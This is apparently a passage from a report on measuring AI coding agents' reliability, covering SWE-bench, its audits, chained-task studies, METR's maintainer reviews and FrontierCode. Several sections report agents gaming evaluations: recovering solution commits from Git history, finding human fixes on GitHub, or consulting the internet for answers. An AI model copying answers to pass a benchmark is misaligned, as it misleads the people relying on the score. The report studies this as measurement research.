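The earlier example, in which hidden AI use halved the gap between agents and people, is one case of a general formula. If unaided people's changes fail at a rate *h*, agents' changes fail at a rate *a*, and a share *c* of the human group is really AI code, the measured human rate is

*m* = (1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *a*

The measured gap, *a* − *m*, is then (1 − *c*) times the true gap. With 20% contamination, a fifth of the difference vanishes, whichever group is more reliable. Rearranging the equation recovers the human rate:

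*h* = (*m* − *c* × *a*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose maintainers revert 3.0% of visible agent changes and 2.0% of apparently human ones. If agents wrote 20% of the apparently human changes, and maintainers revert those at the same 3.0% rate, the rate for unaided people is (2.0 − 0.2 × 3.0) / 0.8, or 1.75%. The table shows how this estimate changes with the share of hidden agent changes.

| AI share of the apparent human group | Corrected human revert rate | True gap, in percentage points | Agent rate divided by human rate |
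|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.89% | 1.11 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 1.75% | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| 40% | 1.33% | 1.67 | 2.25 |

Counting human changes as agent changes, for example when the author is a person named Claude, also shrinks the measured gap. If a share *c* of the apparent human changes are really from agents and a share *e* of the apparent agent changes are really from humans, the measured gap is (1 − *c* − *e*) times the true one. With *c* at 20% and *e* at 10%, the measured gap is 70% of the true gap.

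Contamination of the human group can make agents pass a parity test they should fail. Suppose the margin is the half point from the question above, and the true revert rate is 2.7% for agents and 2.0% for unaided people. With clean groups of 15,000 changes each, the agents would pass in a given half-year about 0.3% of the time. If agents wrote half of the human group without disclosure, the measured gap would shrink to 0.35 points and they would pass about 21% of the time. Collecting more data makes this worse. With 200,000 changes per group, they would pass more than 90% of the time, because the estimate would be more tightly centered on 0.35 points, which is within the margin.

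The correction assumes that hidden AI code fails as often as visible AI code, which may well be false. In the example with 20% contamination, if the hidden code comes mainly from experienced developers who check it closely, and fails only 2.0% of the time, the human rate is 2.0% and needs no correction. If it comes mainly from people who paste in code they haven't read, and fails 5% of the time, the human rate is 1.25% and the true gap is 1.75 points. Hidden code that fails more often than visible code could make agents look more reliable than people when the two are equally reliable. Nobody can measure the failure rate of hidden code directly, because that would require identifying the code first.

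The contamination share also changes over time. If it rose from 10% to 40% while agents and people stayed exactly as reliable as before, the measured gap would shrink by a third, and a forecaster could mistake that for progress. The census's revert and bug-tracing comparisons have this problem too. As a precaution, the forecaster can remove from the human group any project that has an agent's configuration file but no signed commits, since its unsigned changes are the most doubtful, and then repeat the comparison for several plausible values of *c* to check whether the conclusion holds.

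## Reading benchmarks that grade code with tests

In a benchmark, researchers run the agent themselves, so they know it wrote the code. No maintainer corrects its work, so the score reflects the agent's own output. But an automated grader decides whether each change is right by running tests, so the score is only as reliable as those tests. Most benchmarks built on real projects follow the method of SWE-bench, released in 2023.

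### Building and grading a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a GitHub issue and changed the project's tests, since a contributor who edits the tests has probably added one that checks the fix. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty of the original pull requests.

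For each task, the agent receives the issue text and the repository from just before the fix. It edits the code, and the grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass after the edit, which shows that the agent hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. In 60% of tasks, there is only one fail-to-pass test, and a typical task has another 51 tests of older behaviour. The golden patch, the human-written change that the project accepted, edits 33 lines on average in a codebase of 438,000 lines.

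One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line. Django checked names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The dollar sign matches the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a final newline. The golden patch replaces the dollar sign in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. One test checks that Django rejects a name ending in a newline, and it fails on the old code and passes on the new. Other tests check that Django accepts ordinary names and rejects names with spaces. These pass on both versions and would catch an agent that had made the rule too loose or too strict.

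Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI announced a smaller set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). Three software engineers read each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept. Most of these are small, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The engineers estimated that someone who knew the project could finish 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Those estimates may be optimistic, since people who tried four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes for METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

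### Scores from 2% to 95%

Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, solved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench. The table gives scores for later models on SWE-bench Verified and on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. All of these figures are out of date because newer models have replaced all the models listed.

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
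|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.2% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 23.3% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Developers reported the 2026 scores themselves, and R&D World (2026) compiled them. The 80.9% comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*. Mythos 5 scored above 95%, which the Manifold question described earlier uses as a threshold for performance close to that of strong human engineers.

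*SWE-Bench Pro*, from the data company Scale, describes a benchmark designed to be harder and less familiar to models. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with reference patches that average 107 lines across four files. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and another 276 come from startups' private code. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one.

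Better models explain only part of the rise in the table. Each score measures a model together with its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and runs the loop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on Verified without a custom scaffold and 70.2% with one, and Brand and Denain got 33% from a DeepSeek model whose developer reported 57.6%. GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on Scale's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% when the benchmark came out, probably because Scale has since let most models take more steps and spend more. A trend line fitted to these scores tracks model improvement only if the scaffold and the limits stay fixed.

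By November 2026, developers were reporting other benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omits SWE-bench Pro and reports FrontierSWE v2 scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each, such as rewriting Git in another programming language or training a model to forecast the weather. These are large projects built from a brief, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models make small changes to someone else's library. Anthropic also lists FrontierCode 2.0, on which no model has reached 50%. Open-source maintainers wrote its grading criteria, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

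DeepSWE is closer to ordinary open-source work. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 new tasks for 91 active projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them. A hand-written grader for each task checks what the software does rather than how the agent built it. Specific Labs went further by licensing private company code for its benchmark, on which the best agent scored 38.8% (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one unusually hard task can shift the result by several points.

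### Correct code that fails the tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

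In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One task was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, include type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the human contributor chose, so an agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail before any checks ran. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the issue asked for. A pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three separate bugs, but the benchmark described only the last. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

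The 82 bad tasks OpenAI found make up 16.4% of the benchmark even if every task outside its audit is sound, which is well above what Brand and Denain had estimated. They took the five best submissions of mid-2025 and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, which implies about 30 bad tasks among the 85, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%, and they concluded that the true figure lay between 5% and 10%.

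Brand and Denain meant to judge strictly and set an upper bound, so OpenAI's higher estimate conflicts with theirs. OpenAI had a reason to dislike the benchmark, because a rival then held the top score on it. But it examined more than three times as many tasks and put more people on each, so its count deserves more weight. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats the 5% to 10% estimate under the label "Flawed".

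Both audits covered tasks that models tended to fail, so they were well suited to finding tests that reject good code but not tests that accept bad code. Tests that accept bad code matter more to anyone studying reliability. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain mention research in which agents' patches passed the grader, but running the project's whole test suite showed that they had broken something else.

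### Answers from memory and answers on disk

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning Verified was contamination: the models' training data had included tasks or solutions. The company used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task over 15 turns, varying the prompts to elicit memorized details. All three reproduced the golden patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the Django username task, returned the new pattern and the line numbers of the change.

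A model's memory of a project helps most when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including another Django task whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1, and to hidden tests that would check the new behaviour.

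Agents have also found answers inside the test environment. The SWE-bench Pro environment contained each project's full Git history, including the later commit with the solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found Claude models passing tasks by reading that commit. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers, summarises a Datacurve talk reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the solution from the history in 25% of the trials examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, while Gemini models did so in about 1% and GPT models in none. These figures count attempts, not successes, the talk did not give the exact number of trials, and Datacurve offers a competing benchmark. The problem is easy to fix, and Epoch AI does so by deleting all history after the issue and cutting off the network before it runs Verified.

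### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, and two groups reviewed them. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). For 9.4% of all 731 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents reached that verdict on only 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions.

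These counts suggest a rough ceiling on the score an agent can earn honestly. If the tasks with lax tests can be passed and the other broken tasks can't, an agent that solved every sound task would score about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents' count. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. A capable agent can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, so the score alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5 guessed well or used remembered or stolen answers.

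### One codebase, many changes

Before each task, SWE-bench resets the code to a version that maintainers had accepted. In a real project, an agent builds on its own earlier work, including mistakes that nobody noticed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how much this hurts performance. It turns the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one, and never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests.

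Ten agents solved an average of 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time. At the end of a chain, the project passed all its hidden tests only 51% of the time, and only 39% of chains had no failed request or newly broken test along the way. The 39% is close to what compounding alone would produce, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of getting through 20 independent requests. Opus 5.5 did best, with all hidden tests passing at the end of 67% of chains and no failed request or newly broken test in 56%. Fable 5, which scores 95.0% on Verified, reached 51.5% and 38% on the same two measures.

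Later requests may go worse because agents write code that is harder to build on, or because they leave mistakes that spoil what comes next. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations by giving agents the same requests on top of their own earlier code and on top of the developers' code. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did only one percentage point worse on average with their own code. After one unnoticed mistake, the failure rate of the next request rose by 18 points. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, which explains part of the increase, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often when agents started from the developers' code.

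The agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model, because they stopped once their own tests passed, and those tests missed the mistake. When asked whether a finished change was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling them only that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but it also made them break working tests in more chains.

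Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached the same conclusion with a different design. They built 100 sequences of three changes each and had agents attempt every later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of the agent's. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code than on the developers'. The gap was 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. Two-thirds of the repositories with the agents' own patches already failed an earlier test before the next task began, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on those repositories ended with all tests passing. When the agents' earlier code passed all its tests and the next task wasn't already done, they did no worse than on the developers' code.

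Both studies use only Python projects, many of them small, and both judge code by whether tests pass. *SWE-CI* (2026) uses the same standard, since it defines maintainability as whether later changes work. None of these measures accounts for how easily a maintainer can read the code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tracks how verbose and badly structured code becomes as an agent keeps extending it, and cites research finding that model-written code is more complex per line than human code. It also cites an earlier benchmark that chained agents' work across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

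A maintained project normally has the outside check that these experiments withheld, so its results should fall between the single-task scores and the chain scores. They should be nearer the chain scores where nobody records a review, as in much of the agent work described earlier.

### What a high score says about reliability

Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that saturation on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects unaided. Contamination weakens that argument, but it is supported by the 95% that Cuadron and Gupta measured on single requests from a newer and more carefully audited set of tasks. A forecaster can reasonably take a score above 80% as a sign that agents usually fix small, clearly described bugs when the existing code is sound and well tested.

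A high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that AI writes code as reliably as people do, because the benchmarks have no human failure rate. The golden patch, the human fix used as the reference solution, always passes because the tests are chosen so that it does. bbrown1867's pytest fix resolved an issue, came with tests and was merged, so it could have been a golden patch. An agent that copied it exactly, including the plugin failure it caused, would have passed. Tests also miss the style and design problems that lead maintainers to reject working code.

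The last few percentage points on Verified are the least informative. With 82 flawed tasks, an agent that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score 83.6%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, failing only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may reflect skill at guessing what the maintainers wanted, and others probably reflect memory, so an agent with a better memory could outscore a more reliable one. With 500 tasks and a score near 95%, sampling error alone is about two points either way, so the half-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is too small to show which is better.

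In the earlier calculation, distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 2.5% one required about 9,700 changes per group. A 500-task benchmark with one flawed task in six can't detect that difference. Forecasters should therefore not count gains above about 84% on Verified, or 75% on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, as evidence of progress towards parity unless the same models also improve on fresh tasks or on long chains.

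## Testing whether maintainers would accept the code

Automated graders miss most of the problems that lead maintainers to reject working code. The obvious remedy is to ask maintainers whether they would merge agents' changes. METR has tried this twice, using its own staff as reviewers in 2025 and actual maintainers in 2026. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write their standards as grading criteria, so it can score each new model without further maintainer reviews.

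### A small trial in 2025

METR (2025) took 18 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The original human solutions had taken 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests that came with those solutions, and its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR threw out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. Staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

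Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not properly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the original working time. The 11 changes that failed the tests had similar faults in documentation, formatting and style, so whether a change passed was a poor guide to its quality in areas the tests did not cover.

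Fifteen changes by one model are too few for a precise estimate, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR's staff were also guessing at what the projects' maintainers would have decided.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR published the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in March 2026. METR hired four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and agents passed the tests on those 95 about as often as on the full set.

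The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models released between June 2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR deleted leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when someone reported the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them which came from people and which from AI.

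Several models had attempted the same issues, so METR sent maintainers the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in a wave. The maintainers did not become harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

This review differed from ordinary review in two ways. Continuous integration would not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. That was a generous concession, because 14 of the 15 changes in the 2025 trial had lacked adequate tests.

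The main analysis covers the 265 AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted every patch that failed them as rejected, assuming that maintainers would not have merged it. To check this, it had maintainers read 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many more tests that reject correct code. METR's assumption may therefore make the agents look slightly worse than they were.

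### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches and accepted 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. Most rejections of human-written patches therefore seem to have been about finishing touches or taste, and a project's standards can also change in the years after a merge.

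METR treats 68% as the best score that anyone could expect under these conditions, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment, because every golden patch passes its tests.

The division is only right if maintainers are as fussy about a good AI patch as about a good human one and never accept a bad one. Suppose that a share *q* of an agent's patches are as good as golden patches, and that maintainers accept 68% of those but also let through 10% of the rest. An acceptance rate of 34% then means

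0.34 = 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.24 / 0.58, or 41%, instead of 50%. If reviewers sometimes wave weak patches through, the adjusted scores flatter the agents.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 golden patches. Its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, so a raw score of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A maintainer may also have recognised a fix that the project had already merged, which would raise the baseline and lower every agent's adjusted score.

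### How far acceptance fell below the test scores

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The agents passed the grader on about 57% of tasks, so these gaps imply that maintainers would have merged about 32% of all attempts with the adjustment, or 22% without it.

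Of the patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' and 68% of the golden patches. METR's headline finding, that maintainers would reject roughly half of test-passing patches even after allowing for their strictness, is based on these figures. When METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were still about half their scores from the grader, so strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

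### Why the maintainers refused

The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, though many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models of the time.

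Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, commented on these results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He noted that the maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code, and took this as a sign that patches that pass the tests generally work for the project. He attributed the refusals over quality largely to personal opinion.

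Both points need qualifying. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) reports that a meaningful share of the refusals were for failing to fix the problem at all. Reviewers who can't run the code are also likely to miss breakages, and two maintainers who could run it missed the one caused by pytest's one-line fix. The adjustment already accounts for opinions that lead maintainers to reject human patches too, but not for a dislike of habits typical of AI, such as needless comments.

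### Is the gap widening?

METR also fitted straight lines through the five models' scores by release date. After adjustment, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. That difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and it depends heavily on which data are included.

| Data | Average gap, in points | Yearly gain of the grader minus that of maintainers, in points |
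|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 (standard error 5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The leading-models row keeps only models that were the best available when they came out, which removes GPT-5. The difference in trend then shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error three times as large, so it could easily be zero. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores. The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance appears in every row, and METR rightly puts far more weight on it than on the trend. The size of the gap varies by project, but each project had only one or two reviewers, so it's impossible to tell whether the variation comes from the codebases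 or from how strict the reviewers were.

Even the unadjusted figure, the firmest evidence for a widening gap, is no sign that test-passing patches were getting worse, because we would expect the gap in points to widen if their quality had stayed the same. The adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that the grader's pass rate rose about 28 points a year and the raw acceptance rate about 12. If maintainers had kept accepting 39% of the patches that passed the tests, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 11 points a year and the gap would have grown by about 17, close to the 15.5 that METR measured.

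### A reanalysis that finds no progress

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bleaker conclusion from the same five acceptance rates, arguing that they show a possible jump in late 2024 and no improvement since early 2025. It compared three descriptions of the data: a gently rising line, a step up followed by a flat stretch, and a constant rate. It scored each using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the description to four of the models, squares the error in predicting the fifth, and averages the squared errors after leaving out each model in turn.

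The constant had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the sloping line. The post therefore concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. The square roots of the three errors are typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, which are nearly the same. Four of the five models came out between February and September 2025, so when the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it has to extend a line fitted to eight months of data back by another eight. A small error in the four remaining points then becomes a large miss, which penalises the sloping line. The constant also implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although METR saw a large improvement between the two oldest models and the post itself describes a possible step there.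 Because the test cannot detect that jump, it cannot rule out a slower rise afterwards.

Readers of the post raised other objections. The five models mix mid-sized and large ones, and GPT-5, the only one from OpenAI, lowers the end of the series. Without it, the Claude models show some improvement. Acceptance is also all or nothing, so a model can get much closer to a mergeable patch without its score changing, as happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released before the models that many developers credit with a large improvement in coding.

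The post concedes this last point but notes that people had made similar claims throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured the newer models as carefully. Developers also disagree. Andrei Maxim, a Ruby programmer who uses Claude Code, told LeadDev that he had not seen code quality double between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Joel Becker, one of the METR researchers, is more optimistic. The Decoder reports his argument that, with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold shortfall disappears quickly. His argument concerns how soon agents reach a fixed standard, and the five acceptance rates are too few to confirm it.

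### One attempt and no feedback

According to METR, the most important limitation is that the agents could not revise their patches after review, whereas the human contributors usually had revised theirs. An agent could quickly delete a needless comment if a maintainer complained, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the refusals for quality. It does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Because the acceptance rates describe uncorrected first drafts, they are useful for judging how much work a reviewer would face but much less useful for predicting how merged code will behave.

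METR also warns that it studied part of one benchmark with one scaffold, that the issues were old, and that maintainers may change their standards as they see more AI code. The models in the study are also all at least a year old, and METR's *Notes*, a running list of its informal research updates, lists no repeat of the study with 2026 models as of 16 November.

Claude Mythos 5 passes 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers accepted its test-passing patches at the same rate as those of the 2024 and 2025 models, about 57% of the rate for golden patches, its adjusted score would be roughly 54%. Because the model already passes nearly all the tasks, almost all further progress on this measure would have to come from better patch quality. A repeat of the study would need to test whether quality has improved. It should use new issues, because some recent models can reproduce golden patches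 from memory, and a maintainer who reviewed such a copy would be judging the human fix again.

### FrontierCode: maintainers' standards as a grading scheme

Hiring maintainers to read every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to avoid this. Cognition worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent, like a human contributor, has to work out much of what the maintainer wants by reading the codebase.

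For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The criteria cover whether the change works, breaks nothing else, and stays within the scope of the request, as well as the project's build and formatting checks, the agent's own tests, and how well the code fits the rest of the project. Tests and commands check what they can, and a language model judges matters such as readability. Because a good solution may name a function differently from the reference solution, another language model can adapt the tests to the agent's code before they run. This deals with the `get_annotation` type of unfairness that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

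The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would stop a merge. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. A patch that meets them all passes, and its score is the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and satisfies 85% of the rubric on each of those 40, its pass rate is 40% and its score is 34%. Cognition's headline figures are scores, so they understate how often a patch meets the maintainer's minimum requirements.

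One of the more original checks requires the agent's own tests to fail on the old, unfixed code, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. Merged fixes don't always meet this requirement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. Of the 28 with tests to check, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly expected, because a speed-up doesn't change a program's results and only a timing test would show that it was missing. But nine of the 30 fixes brought no significant gain or made the software slower, and nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests never reached.

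A maintainer's approval therefore does not prove that a change works. This also applies to METR's study, where maintainers judged the patches mostly by reading them and probably accepted some faulty ones.

### The LOG_WARNING task

One published example comes from jsonschema, a C++ tool. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the output channel programs use for problems. It then has to use this function for every warning in the codebase.

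The maintainer wants every line of a multi-line warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error. Users would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could detect the difference. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each message would go to the file, and the rest would still go to the screen.

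This criterion is a blocker, so the patch gets zero. The objection is sound, and it resembles bluetech's point about plugins resetting pytest's flags. But in an ordinary review the maintainer would leave one comment and the agent would fix the problem in a minute or two. FrontierCode doesn't let the agent revise its patch, so it has the same main limitation as METR's study. It is also stricter than a reliability measure should be, because the patch has no bug now and may never cause one.

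### Who runs the benchmark

Cognition has a commercial reason to favour a benchmark that makes AI coding look unsolved, since it sells a product that promises to close the gap. It chose the tasks, approved the grading and does not plan to release the tasks. Keeping them private protects them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page in its benchmark directory, labels the benchmark "Not enough info". It also shows that models ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

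Lu and colleagues do describe serious checks. Task authors had to try to cheat their own rubrics with incomplete solutions, and write valid alternatives to check that the rubrics didn't reject them. Cognition reports a rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% below SWE-bench Pro's, but the company made that comparison itself, on tasks nobody else can see.

### Scores from three versions

FrontierCode has three versions, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing its version and subset. On version 1.0, in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on Main, the 100 hardest tasks. It scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 and 13.4% on Diamond, the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Cognition ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and reported the best setting, which slightly raises all the scores.

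*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which came out soon afterwards, scored 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. With 50 tasks, each score could be off by several points in either direction, but this is still a large improvement on a fixed test of what maintainers want. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have stopped improving at writing mergeable code.

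Version 1.1 came out the same month. It gives zero to runs in which the agent unfairly used the internet to consult a source containing the solution. Between June and October its leading score rose only from 53.5% to 54.6%, a difference well within the noise for 100 tasks. Progress may really have paused, or the remaining tasks may be unusually hard or badly graded. Outsiders can't tell which because the tasks are private.

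Cognition released version 2.0 on 27 October and published scores on both versions for the same models, some of which the table shows.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

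Scores are lower on version 2.0 because its tasks are harder, not because the models got worse. It draws on 55% more projects, its reference solutions change 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers alone lower scores. An agent that meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them on 48% of tasks with seven blockers and on 35% of tasks with ten. Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

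A trend has to come from one version and one subset, and so far each combination has only a few months of data. If a forecaster joined the versions, the top score would appear to rise from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October and then drop nine points, though the last two scores belong to the same model. No single conversion factor can correct this, because Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its score on the new version and Kimi K3 kept 40%.

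### What a human contributor would score

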